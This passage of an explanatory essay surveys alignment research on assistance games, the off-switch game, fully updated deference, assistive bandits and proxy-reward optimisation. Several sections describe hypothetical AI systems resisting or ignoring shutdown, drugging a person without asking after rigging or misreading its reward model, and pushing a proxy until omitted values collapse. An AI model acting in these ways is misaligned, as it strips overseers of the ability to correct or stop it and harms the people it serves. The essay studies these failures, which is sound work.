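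Armstrong objected that the person in Taylor's example gives the same answers before and after taking heroin, and real people don't. An AI might predict that she would ask for more once she had been forced to take some. If it also assumes that she is rational and knows her reward, it can't attribute this to addiction and has to conclude that she likes heroin only when somebody has forced it on her. Armstrong compared this to threatening a person with a gun and telling her to report that she is maximally happy. An AI with a sensible model of people would conclude that she is lying, but one that assumes people are rational would conclude that she loves being threatened.

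The argument resumed in 2020 between Armstrong, Steiner and Rohin Shah, who was then preparing a paper on assistance games. Shah distinguished two designs. In the first, an estimator infers the person's reward by a fixed rule, and a separate, more capable actor tries to get a high score from it. Shah agreed that this actor would rig the estimator. In the second, an assistance game, a single system both learns and acts, so there is no separate estimator to rig. With a bad model of the human, such an AI might give someone heroin to find out whether she likes it, conclude that she does, and supply more. Shah argued that this AI would be wrong but would not have rigged anything. Steiner added that Armstrong's example looked more like ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The human in an assistance game is trying to cooperate, so if she knew that a second dose would be best for her, she would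 try to tell the AI.

Armstrong's *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* starts from facts that a capable AI could work out about people. They normally refuse heroin if asked beforehand and normally want more once they have had it, but the right phrasing can reverse either answer. An AI that assumes people know their reward must find one reward function that fits all of this. Under one candidate, heroin is bad for people the AI asks first and good for people it drugs first. If the AI comes to believe this, its learning process and its choice of actions both favor drugging people without asking first. It can reach this conclusion without having drugged anyone, because a Bayesian has to account for reactions it can predict as well as those it has seen.

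Given Steiner's point, Armstrong thought assistance games were slightly safer, because the person has a chance to shout that she doesn't want heroin. He thought this difference would disappear with a superintelligent AI, which could predict when she would shout and when she wouldn't, so safety would depend entirely on the bridging law.

Shah accepted most of this. He had claimed that an AI playing an assistance game optimally won't rig its learning relative to that game's prior, not that writing down an assistance game makes an AI safe. Armstrong conceded that he had misunderstood him. They also agreed that people acquiring new preferences is, in Shah's words, "a challenge that assistance games don't even come close to addressing". Armstrong's example was an AI that knows someone would come to love strawberries if she tried them a few times. Most people would let the AI talk her into trying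 them, but nobody would let it force heroin on her. Arguing and forcing may look almost the same to a very persuasive AI, so the bridging law has to include people's own judgement of which changes are acceptable.

The result is the same for the person on heroin whether the AI cheated or reasoned correctly from a false premise, but the difference matters a great deal to designers. A safeguard that checks whether an AI is biasing its own learning would pass the AI in Armstrong's example, because its learning is unbiased if its premise is taken as true.

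### When does it pay an AI to let a person stop it?

Instead of asking what someone wants in general, an AI can propose a particular plan and let her veto it, as in the off-switch game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues express the value of waiting for her verdict, compared with the better of acting at once and switching off, as

Δ = E[π(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0).

Here *U* is what the plan is worth to the human, π(*U*) is the probability that she allows a plan of that worth, and E is the average over the AI's beliefs. The AI gains by deferring whenever Δ is positive.

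Suppose a plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 6 − 8 = −2, so without help the AI would switch itself off and get 0. If the human can tell whether the plan is good, she allows it when it is and stops it when it isn't, so waiting for her decision is worth 6. If she would approve the plan either way, waiting is worth −2, the same as acting without asking, and the AI does better to switch itself off.

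She doesn't need perfect judgement for waiting to be worthwhile. If she approves every good plan and a share *x* of the bad ones, waiting is worth 6 − 8*x*, which is positive as long as she approves fewer than three-quarters of the bad plans.

But the AI computes Δ from its model of her. If it assumes that she knows what she wants when she actually approves everything, it will wait for her verdict expecting 6 and get −2. The off switch works, but she doesn't know she should press it. If the AI instead realises that she can't tell, it has no reason to wait. The known-reward assumption made the trusting AI stop asking about money too soon, but here it has the opposite effect and makes the AI more willing to defer. Designers who follow the advice to build a realistic human model may therefore end up with an AI that has less reason to defer to people.

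Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that consequence. If a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool alone, they write, it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. Their main theorem is that an AI never loses by deferring to a rational human, and strictly gains if it thinks the plan might be good and might be bad. For a human who makes mistakes, and an AI whose beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they derive

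Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(*C*).

E[π′] measures how strongly her decision responds to the plan's value, and Pr(*C*) is the probability that she overrules the AI's best guess. The first product is what the AI could learn from her, and the second is what it would lose if her interventions were random.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an AI does best when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Making it as uncertain as possible, which the formula might seem to favor, left it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

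Later versions of the game add conditions on when the AI defers. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that with a boundedly rational human, the AI leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the AI can know things the human doesn't, and under the best joint strategy it sometimes avoids shutdown even when she is perfectly rational. Letting the two exchange limited messages can make the AI defer less. Neth (2025) argues more generally in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that an AI might not defer because it might not value learning, or might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences.

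### What happens when there is nothing left to learn?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their model is limited because the human's decision is the AI's only source of information about the plan. If the AI had other sources, it might disable its off switch, learn from them and then decide. In the example above, suppose the AI could learn whether the plan is good by reading the person's old messages. It would then get 6 without consulting her, while waiting for her would be worth only 5.4 if she blocks even one good plan in ten.

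An AI that defers to people because it is uncertain what they want will stop deferring once it has learned all it can, and it can predict this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains it with an AI that has three theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When the AI starts making blue paperclips, its programmer lunges for the off switch, and the AI learns that blue was wrong. Letting people take over now looks better than guessing between the other two theories, which is the argument for assistance games. But the AI can do better still by resisting shutdown, finding out whether people want red paperclips or yellow staples, and filling the universe with those.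 It can't learn from the programmer's horror that people want none of the three, because that was never one of its theories.

The essay also relays Russell's reply to Yudkowsky that the AI goes wrong only because its designers gave zero probability to the truth, and that they should start it with a prior that rules out very little. Even if the prior excluded the exact truth, an AI whose reward was 0.1 per cent off might still give people 99.9 per cent of what they could have had, far more than they would achieve on their own. The off-switch theorem also applies to "keep observing", so the AI should ask about that too unless it is certain that people would allow it.

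Yudkowsky replied that the AI will stop exploring, even if it is still uncertain, once it expects that no further evidence is worth the effort of gathering. It then acts on the average of the remaining possibilities. He believes that for any updating rule people currently know how to write down, this average will be so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about. Unless the rule were perfect, people would need to be able to switch the AI off, and it would resist.

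The essay's author declined to judge between them but said the main question was whether an AI can end up with a wrong model of human wants that nothing will correct. The known-reward assumption could lead to this. No value of θ in the game represents a person who hasn't made up her mind, so the AI could run out of useful questions and settle on a complete reward function that she never had. How much harm would follow is less clear. Yudkowsky offered no proof about all the rules people could write down, and Russell's 99.9 per cent assumes that a small error in the reward stays small after a powerful AI maximises it.

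Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, defends the older optimism on different grounds, arguing that a request to shut down is itself strong evidence that carrying on could be catastrophic, particularly if people can express how worried they are. In the money example, the trusting AI was 96 per cent sure that the person wanted only money. Suppose she now tries to stop it, and it thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that someone who wanted only money would do this and a 90 per cent chance that anyone else would. Its confidence that she wants only money falls to 21 per cent, and it should stop. Thorstad argues that anyone who expects an AI to resist in such a case must assume that it is badly confused about human preferences or largely indifferent to them, and that nobody has properly defended this assumption.

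### What if the AI's model is wrong from the start?

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming mistake can lead an AI to disregard what a human tells it. In Carey's game, an AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Since θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The human knows θ and tells the AI what to do. But there is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has typed a plus instead of a minus, in which case the AI believes the risky action is worth 2 or 54. It then prefers the risky action whatever θ is, so nothing the human tells it about θ changes its choice.

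One time in twenty, the AI has the faulty reward and θ is 1. The human then loses 50, which lowers her average by 2.5. In the other nineteen cases she gains at most 2, which raises her average by at most 1.9. She therefore loses on average, whatever she does. An off switch doesn't help if the AI decides whether to obey it, because the faulty AI has no reason to.

Carey then tries ways to fix this. If programmers hard-code the AI to obey a shutdown command, the human can recommend the safe action and shut the AI down if it ignores her. This yields 1 when the AI works and 0 when it doesn't, or 0.9 on average. But if the AI can find a route on which the human never gets to use the switch, the faulty AI takes it and the losses return. A large reward for shutting down makes even a working AI shut down, so the AI achieves nothing. A reward exactly equal to what the AI expects to lose by shutting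 down works if avoiding the switch has some small disadvantage for the AI, but fails if it has some small benefit.

The off-switch theorem doesn't prevent any of this, because it assumes that the AI draws correct conclusions about θ from what it sees. A sign error in the code and the known-reward assumption's mistake about people both break that condition, and more evidence may not correct either. Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should depend on as little as possible, ideally one small module that programmers can verify and that works even if the rest of the system is wrong. Carey thought that such a system could probably still be an assistance game. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* also doesn't rely on uncertainty alone, and makes deference a separate objective that takes priority over the AI's task.

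Freedman and Gleave describe milder failures. In their version of the off-switch game, the AI has 100 rounds and two possible actions. It proposes one action, and the human tells it to shut down. The AI concludes that this action was bad, but the other might be good and 99 rounds remain, so it ignores the command, does nothing for a round and then proposes the other action. Letting the human say "wait" as well as "shut down" can restore obedience, because the AI can then take "shut down" to mean that neither action is worth taking. In most of their cases, the disobedient AI pauses or looks for more information, and is unlikely to carry out the plan the human has just rejected.

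A household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug and rinsing each plate would be safe but nearly useless, so a good one will sometimes act without asking. It should do so when the interruption would be worse than the mistake that asking might prevent. An AI that overestimates how well people know what they want will underestimate the risk of a mistake and start acting without permission too early.

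## What does the assumption cost in everyday assistance?

An AI that assumes people know what they want can be very helpful to someone who does. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained one to help people build houses in Minecraft without telling it what the finished house should look like.

### Building from a blueprint

The player sees the finished house as a transparent blueprint over the game, while the assistant sees only the blocks already in place and what the player does. The pair gains 1 point when either of them places or removes a block correctly and loses 1 point when either makes a mistake. The building area is 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and each position can hold any of ten materials, including air. This allows more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20.

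A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed at this task. Without access to the goal, the assistant got most blocks wrong early in training, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues turned to AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go at a superhuman level by searching through possible sequences of moves. Its search requires the game's rules and a way to determine who has won. An assistant can't search this way directly, because what happens next depends on the player and the score depends on a blueprint it can't access. In AssistanceZero, the neural network therefore also predicts which material belongs at each position and what the player will do next, for use in the search.

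Training also required a simulated player, and the team compared eight. Two were near-optimal planners that finished about 80 per cent of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25 per cent. Assistants that trained with these planners did worst. The best assistants trained with simulated players that combined planning with imitation of real players. So an AI that overestimates how efficiently a person pursues a goal will be less helpful, even when she knows the goal perfectly.

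A simulated player working alone placed or removed 245 blocks per house. With AssistanceZero's help the number fell to 179, and the assistant built 26 per cent of the house. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert, much as chatbots are in the first stage after pretraining, saved the player only about four actions.

Sixteen real people then each built a house once alone and once with each of three assistants, in random order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, the imitating assistant's 1.7 and an expert human's 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. AssistanceZero responded well to corrections. In one case it had built the walls too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

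The blueprint makes the known-reward assumption true. The player has no reason to experiment, so if she breaks a block, she is almost certainly correcting a mistake. But someone designing a house as she went along might break a block to see how the wall looked without it. The study shows that assistance games can work on a large problem when the assumption holds.

### What the new theorems take for granted

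Two mathematical results from 2026 also concern people who know their goal. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, a human and an assistant interact repeatedly and must learn to understand each other. In each round, the human sees her current preference and acts. The assistant sees only her action, responds, and then learns the reward they both received.

The main difficulty is the number of joint strategies. With ten possible preferences and four actions each for the person and the assistant, there are 4¹⁰ × 4⁴, or about 268 million. The paper's algorithms avoid searching through them all by using the fact that adding a response to the assistant's repertoire helps less when the repertoire is already large. Over time, the pair's average reward reaches at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient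 algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

Over *T* rounds, the total shortfall below that 63 per cent mark grows roughly as *T*^(3/4), or as √*T* if the two agree on a code beforehand. If each round is worth at most 1 point, the shortfall over 10,000 rounds is 1,000 points without a code and 100 with one, ignoring constants and logarithms.

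The human in this game sees her preference exactly in every round, and can also work out what reward any other combination of actions would have brought. Someone choosing between two dishes in a restaurant can't do that, because she doesn't know how the other one would have tasted. The paper also proves fundamental limits on learning to assist when an adversary can choose each preference in response to earlier rounds. If a person's tastes develop with experience, her preferences also depend on what came before, so the main guarantee doesn't cover her, even though she isn't an adversary.

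*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* shows how an AI can get more information from a single action. In its example, two blocks are already stacked, and a human and a robot will each add one more. The human wants either a wide shape, with both new blocks at the side, or a tall one, with one at the side and one on top.

Someone who wants the wide shape has to put her block at the side. Someone who wants the tall shape could put hers in either place, so an ordinary robot expects her to choose the side half the time. If the robot starts with a probability of 0.25 that she wants the wide shape, a block at the side raises this only to

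0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4.

The robot still gives the tall shape a higher probability, so it completes that shape by putting its block on top. If she puts her own block on top instead, the robot puts its block at the side, and they still get the tall shape. If the robot's starting probability for the wide shape is below one-third, she can't get that shape whatever she does.

The robot can fix this by assuming that she chooses her action partly to inform it. Someone who wants the tall shape then does better to put her block on top, because the robot might misread a block at the side. A robot that expects this can take a block at the side as proof that the person wants the wide shape. She loses nothing by signalling this way, since the side was the right place for her block anyway. The paper proves that in any game where people can signal every goal without loss, one round of such reasoning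 produces an optimal strategy.

The proof assumes a perfectly rational human who knows her goal, and the only test is a simulation of the two-shape example. The paper argues that this robot responds more readily to people even if its model of them is inaccurate. But an AI that reads more purpose into people's actions is also more easily misled by actions that weren't aimed at a goal. If the human put a block at the side only to see how it looked, this robot would become certain that she wanted the wide shape, while the ordinary robot would keep some doubt.

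### When the person is still finding out

Chan and colleagues studied how to help someone who is learning what she likes by trying things. They adapted the multi-armed bandit, a standard model of trial and error. In this model, a player repeatedly chooses among options, like slot machines, without knowing their average rewards. She has to balance trying new options against returning to the best one so far. The usual measure of performance is regret, the reward lost compared with always taking the best option.

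In the assistive multi-armed bandit, a person asks for an option based on what she has had before and how much she enjoyed it. The AI sees her request and decides which option she gets. It never sees how much she enjoys the result, so her requests are its only evidence of what she likes.

Suppose a machine makes someone either green or black tea. A cup she enjoys is worth 1 and any other cup is worth 0. She would enjoy 70 per cent of cups of green tea and 50 per cent of cups of black, so a cup of black is worth 0.2 less to her on average than a cup of green.

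If she already knows that she prefers green but presses the wrong button one time in five, the machine can simply count her requests and make whichever tea she has asked for most often. Proposition 1 in the paper puts a limit on her expected total regret under this rule:

Σ (μ* − μᵢ) / (√*f*\* − √*f*ᵢ)².

Here μ* and μᵢ are the average rewards of the best option and of a worse option *i*, *f*\* and *f*ᵢ are how often she asks for each, and the sum runs over all worse options. For the two teas, the sum is 0.2 / (√0.8 − √0.2)² = 1. However many cups the machine makes, its mistakes will lose her at most one enjoyable cup in total. Without its help, she would lose 0.04 per cup, or 40 over 1,000 cups.

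The total is finite because her slips are independent and average out, so the probability that black tea is ahead in the count shrinks exponentially as requests accumulate. Someone learning alone cannot do as well on every such problem. On some of them, her regret must keep growing at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds, because she can never entirely stop checking the alternatives.

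Now suppose she knows how much she likes black tea but has never tried green. She starts with a cup of green and from then on asks for whichever tea has the better average. There is a 30 per cent chance that she doesn't enjoy the first cup. If she doesn't, green has an average of 0 and black is still at 0.5, so she asks for black. The machine has now counted one request for each. If it breaks the tie by following her latest request, she gets black tea, her average for green stays at 0, and neither she nor the machine ever chooses green again.

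She loses 0.2 per cup from then on. Since this happens at least 30 per cent of the time, the average loss is at least 0.06 per cup, or about 60 over 1,000 cups, and the total keeps growing. Proposition 4 generalises this result to cases in which a learner always asks for the best option so far, an AI copies her most frequent request, and the average loss per round never falls to zero.

She would have got stuck without the machine too, but the machine was supposed to help. It fails because it overestimates its evidence. Her 900 requests for black tea would be 900 separate indications that she prefers it if she knew her own taste, but they all rest on a single disappointing cup.

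### How an AI can help a learner

The machine could avoid this trap by occasionally making green tea without being asked. Proposition 2 applies to any learner who asks most often for the option with the best average so far. The AI tries every option on a fixed schedule, less and less often but without ever stopping, and otherwise makes what she has requested most. It could make green tea whenever the cup's number is a perfect square, which is 10 of the first 100 cups but only 100 of the first 10,000. Her opinion of green tea becomes accurate, her requests come to reflect it, and the average loss per cup falls towards zero, even though the machine never learns how much she enjoyed any cup.

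Some people are poor at learning alone but easy to help. A person who follows the rule "win-stay, lose-shift" asks for the same thing again if she enjoyed it and for something else if she didn't. With the two teas, she gives up green after every bad cup, so she drinks it only five-eighths of the time, however long she goes on. But the machine can infer from each request whether she enjoyed her last cup, so it can use the best known method for bandit problems as if it had seen the rewards itself. Proposition 5 shows that she and the machine together can do as well as an ideal learner working alone.

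The AI needs information from a person, and a good learner doesn't necessarily provide more of it. Across a range of strategies in their simulations, Chan and colleagues found a correlation of −0.82 between how much a person's first five requests revealed about the best option and how much regret remained with an AI's help. In *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018) had found something similar about the AI's ability when they paired real people with AI agents. A better agent didn't always make a better team, and in some settings a worse agent improved the team's performance.

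Helping a learner can still be slow. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) analyses a recommender system that sees only whether a user accepts each suggestion. The user learns what she likes by trying what she accepts, and she rejects a suggestion only when she is confident that something else is better, so an acceptance reveals little. To find her best option with a probability of error δ, the system needs a number of recommendations proportional to 1/δ. If it could see how much she enjoyed each item, a number proportional to log(1/δ) would be enough. Reducing the risk of error from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 therefore takes ten times as many recommendations instead of one and a half times as many. The paper proves that no algorithm can avoid this 1/δ growth, even if it models the user correctly.

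### What the wrong model cost in simulations

Chan and colleagues tested their theory with four options and 50 rounds. Each option paid 1 or 0, and its probability of paying 1 was set at random. They trained neural networks to assist different kinds of simulated people, including five kinds of learner and one person who knew the best option but sometimes chose at random. Then they paired each network with every kind of person and averaged the results over 100,000 runs.

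The table gives the change in a learner's total reward compared with having no help.

| How the person learns | AI models her learning correctly | AI assumes she already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the best option so far, with occasional random choices (ε-greedy) | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats what she enjoyed, otherwise switches (win-stay, lose-shift) | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Asks for each option as often as it seems likely to be the best (Thompson sampling) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
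| Favours options she is unsure about, with some randomness (upper credible limit) | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Follows a nearly ideal learning rule (Gittins index) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

In every case but one, wrongly assuming that the person already knew what she liked was worse than giving no help. The ε-greedy learner lost the most, and did 6.08 points worse than with an AI that had the correct model of her. Someone who knew the best of four such options from the start would collect about 40 points on average, so a loss of 3.95 points is about a tenth of what was available. The nearly ideal learner lost a little even when the AI had the correct model, because the training method only approximates the best way to assist.

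The exception matters because other researchers had used this learner's strategy, upper credible limit, to model how people behave in bandit experiments. With her, the false assumption still gained 1.28 points, possibly because her choices include a lot of randomness, which an AI can average out whether or not it knows that she is learning. If real people resemble her more than they resemble the other four, the assumption may often help, though less than a correct model would.

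An AI can know that someone is still learning what she wants, be wrong about how she learns, and leave her worse off than if she had acted alone. The ε-greedy learner lost between 0.11 and 2.20 points when the AI mistook her for another kind of learner, which is still less than the 3.95 she lost when it assumed she already knew what she wanted. In four of the 20 mismatched pairings, however, the wrong learning model was worse than assuming knowledge. For example, the win-stay, lose-shift learner lost 2.21 points when the AI expected the nearly ideal learner, compared with 1.97 when it assumed she already knew.

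The assumption also made the AI overconfident. In a separate test, Chan and colleagues calculated what an AI should believe about the four options after seeing five requests. For three of the five learners, an AI that assumed the learner already knew what they wanted ended up with a worse estimate of the true rewards than it had before seeing any requests.

In another version of the game, the AI moves first in each round and either chooses an option itself or lets the person choose. After training with someone who was still learning what she liked, the AI first gave her each option in turn so that she could find out what it was like. It then let her choose for a while and watched, and finally settled on her apparent favourite. After training with someone who already knew what she liked, it skipped the first stage. An assistant trained that way would never introduce a person to something she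 hadn't thought of trying.

### Tests with real people

Chan and colleagues point out that simple bandit strategies are stand-ins for real human behaviour. Experiments with people have since tested some of these findings, though under different conditions.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, had 316 people read 50 comics from five series and rate each comic from 1 to 9. Two groups read the same comics in different orders. One rotated through the five series, while the other read ten comics from one series before moving on to the next. If each person's liking for a series were fixed, the order shouldn't have mattered. But even in under half an hour, the order made a significant difference for three of the five series, and readers rated one of the political series 0.57 points higher in rotation. People who read comics every day preferred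 ten in a row, while less frequent readers preferred rotation, by as much as 1.5 points.

Other participants chose each series themselves or received comics from one of four bandit algorithms, all of which assume that tastes are fixed. Ratings added up to an average of 319 out of a possible 450 for participants who chose for themselves, between 308 and 324 for the algorithms, and 302 for participants who read ten comics in a row from each series regardless of taste. Liu and colleagues describe this comparison as exploratory, and their algorithms saw every rating, which is far more information than the AI in the assistive bandit receives. Still, the algorithms did about as well as the readers themselves, even though their assumption was false for these readers.

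Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, studied help with writing, which is closer to what people do with chatbots. Someone who wants an essay with "a unique tone" may not be able to say which tone until they have seen a few. The team trained a language model to offer concrete options when a request is vague and to start writing once the request becomes clear. They compared it with the original model, both with and without instructions to help people discover what they want. Seventy-five people each wrote a story, poem or personal essay with one of the three versions.

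Eighty-four per cent of the people who used the specially trained model rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80 per cent for the original and 72 per cent for the version with instructions. Each group had only about 25 people, so the difference between 84 and 80 per cent is one person. The change in satisfaction over time is more informative, because satisfaction with the trained model was already high after three turns, while the other two started lower and caught up only after more back-and-forth. When a model treated these writers' first request as complete, the result was mostly extra rounds of revision. Only 4 of the 75 conversations contained a genuine reversal of preference, so most people were filling in a vague idea rather than changing their minds.

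### Why the losses stay small

In all these settings, the available options limit how much harm a false assumption can do. In the bandit, the AI chooses from the same four options as the person, and she can't lose more than 1 point in any round. The tea machine can't serve anything worse than black tea. A comic that nobody enjoys wastes a few seconds, and a writer who dislikes a draft can ask for another.

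People can also see most of the mistakes. The Minecraft player notices that the wall is too high and breaks a block, and even a fairly crude assistant could learn from that. The tea drinker who gave up on green after one cup is harder to help, because neither she nor the machine has any sign that something is wrong. Her loss could continue for years, but it stays at 0.2 per cup, and a friend could end it in an afternoon by pouring her some green tea.

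The known-reward assumption can therefore be harmful in everyday assistance without being catastrophic, but this depends on what the AI can do. If it could bring about outcomes far worse than any the person would have chosen for herself, these results would not bound the loss.

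## Why can pursuing part of what someone wants first help and then harm?

In Armstrong's dialogue, the AI concludes that a person wants only money. Suppose she also wants friendship and, using invented numbers, has 100 units of effort to divide between money, *m*, and friendship, *f*, so that *m* + *f* = 100. Her true reward is ln *m* + ln *f*, where ln is the natural logarithm. This logarithm rises by about 0.69 whenever its input doubles, so going from 1 unit of friendship to 2 is worth as much to her as going from 40 to 80. She starts with 10 units of effort on money, and the AI keeps moving effort from friendship to money.

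| Money | Friendship | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 6.80 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.82 |
| 90 | 10 | 6.80 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | about 0 |

Beyond that, her true reward drops without limit, because the logarithm of a number approaching zero has no lowest value.

The first 40 units help her, because she was short of money and had friendship to spare. Once she has 90 units of money, she is nine times as rich as at the start but no better off. The last steps do the most damage. Going from 98 to 99 adds 1 per cent to her money and halves her friendship, so she gains 0.01 in utility and loses 0.69. The proxy reward, *m*, rises the whole way, so an AI that tracks only *m* has no sign that it has passed the best point.

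Leaving friendship out isn't always a mistake. If her true reward were 2*m* + *f*, each unit the AI moved from friendship to money would add 2 to her reward and subtract 1. Her reward would rise from 110 to 200, the highest available to her, when she had all money and no friendship. If it were *m* + 2*f*, the AI would harm her from the first unit it moved, and her reward would fall from 190 to 100.

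The same problem occurs among people. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) recounts how the economists Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that workers shift their effort towards the tasks an employer can measure.

### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when this must end badly. Their model has four parts:

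- a state of the world *s*, which lists the amounts of *L* attributes that a person cares about, each with a floor *b*ᵢ below which it can't go;
- the true reward *U*(*s*), which rises whenever any attribute rises;
- a cost *C*(*s*), which also rises with every attribute, and which limits the AI to states where *C*(*s*) ≤ 0;
- a proxy reward, which rises with each of the *J* attributes it includes and ignores the rest, where *J* is less than *L*.

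In the example, *L* is 2, *J* is 1 and *C* is *m* + *f* − 100. The AI changes the world gradually and may take any route, as long as the proxy reward eventually approaches its highest possible value.

The paper attributes omissions to engineering and cognitive limits. This explanation covers both a person who knows everything she wants but can't list it all and one who has never thought about friendship because she always had plenty. The known-reward assumption makes omissions more dangerous in both cases, because an AI that expects complete answers will treat whatever she leaves out as worthless to her.

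**Theorem 1.** If the world settles at a state *s*\*, then *s*\*ₖ = *b*ₖ for every omitted attribute *k*. Every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its minimum value.

To see why, suppose the AI has stopped while she still has some friendship above the floor. It could take away a little of that friendship and put the freed effort into money. This would raise the proxy reward, so the AI hadn't reached the maximum. The same argument works for any omitted attribute, however little the AI would gain by reducing it.

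A proxy's good record in ordinary life is therefore poor protection against harm once an AI optimises it. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* points out that Theorem 1 explains how correlations, such as the one between money and security, disappear under optimisation, because the AI takes resources from whatever used to accompany the proxy.

Theorem 1 doesn't show that anyone is worse off. If the true reward is 2*m* + *f*, for example, friendship also ends at its floor, but that is the best outcome. To identify the harmful cases, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call optimisation *u*-costly if pushing the proxy reward to its limit eventually brings the true reward down to *u* or lower and keeps it there.

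**Theorem 2.** The set of states where *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u* is compact for every number *u* if and only if, for every *u*, every proxy of the kind described and every omitted attribute *k*, there is a number *B* such that optimisation is *u*-costly whenever *b*ₖ < *B*.

A set of this kind is compact if it includes its own boundary and doesn't extend forever in any direction. So the condition means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either bad or requires more resources than are available. According to the theorem, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, the AI will push the true reward below any given level.

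The money example shows how the proof works. Take *u* to be 6.80, the reward she started with. Since ln *m* + ln *f* is the logarithm of *m* × *f*, a state is at least that good when *m* × *f* is at least 900. Given her budget, this means having between 10 and 90 units of money. So 90 is the most money the AI can get her without leaving her worse off than before. But it can get more than 90 by taking friendship below 10, and an AI that maximises money will do so. For a lower *u* the limit is higher, but the AI can always go past it in the same way. The general proof follows these steps. Compactness guarantees that the proxy reward has a highest value among the acceptable states, and the trade from Theorem 1 then shows that an unacceptable state scores higher still. (Strictly, the model needs a true reward that is defined for negative amounts too, which a logarithm isn't, but the reasoning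 carries over.)

With a true reward of 2*m* + *f*, the set isn't compact. The theorem's test for compactness ignores floors, so she could have 200 units of money and −100 of friendship, for a reward of 300, and keep increasing the reward forever by giving up more friendship for money. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show how to build, when the set isn't compact, at least one incomplete proxy that an AI could pursue to the limit while the true reward keeps returning to an acceptable level.

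The result in Theorem 2 depends on how low the floor is. Suppose family and neighbours make sure that the woman in the example never has less than 20 units of friendship. The AI then stops at 80 units of money, and her true reward rises from 6.80 to 7.38. If the floor is 5, her reward falls to 6.16, and she would have done better without the AI. She breaks even if the floor is 10.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition that is easier to check than compactness. They define an attribute's sensitivity as

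(∂*U*/∂*s*ᵢ) / (∂*C*/∂*s*ᵢ),

which is how much true reward the next unit of resources would buy if the AI spent it on that attribute. Compactness holds if every attribute's sensitivity declines towards zero as she gets more of it, provided that rewards and costs are each a sum of separate terms, one per attribute, and that no attribute ever becomes almost free. In the example, the sensitivity of money is 1/*m*. It falls from 0.1 at the start to 0.01 near the end, while that of friendship rises from 0.011 to 1 by the time she has a single unit left. With 2*m* + *f*, the sensitivities stay at 2 and 1 for ever, so money never stops being the better buy.

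### A recommender system with four goals

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The true reward is the sum of the four. Users' attention and space on the screen are limited, so the squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers give the system a proxy reward that includes only revenue and engagement quality.

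Say the service starts with 1 unit each of revenue and quality and 7 each of diversity and well-being. This uses up the whole budget and is worth a total of 16. (The paper specifies only that diversity and well-being start high.) As the system shifts resources towards revenue and quality, the total rises to 20, when all four are at 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and quality are at 7.07 and the other two are at 0. In the paper's simulation, the true reward likewise rises, levels off and drops quickly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of attributes as the proxy, and each pair eventually left things worse than at the start.

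The loss in this example is limited, though. Because the constraint squares each amount, pushing diversity below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them, so the system gains nothing by going further. The unlimited losses in Theorem 2 require an omitted attribute that can keep falling and, as it falls, keep freeing resources to increase the proxy.

### When is it right to pursue only the likeliest goal?

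Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, argued that behaviour which looks like a clear case of Goodhart's law can be what an AI ought to do. A robot stands in the middle of three squares and can move one square per turn or stay put. Only one of the outer squares gives a reward, which is 1 for every turn the robot spends there. The robot thinks there is a 50.1 per cent chance that it is the left square and a 49.9 per cent chance that it is the right, and it can't find out more. Its best policy is to go left and stay there for ever.

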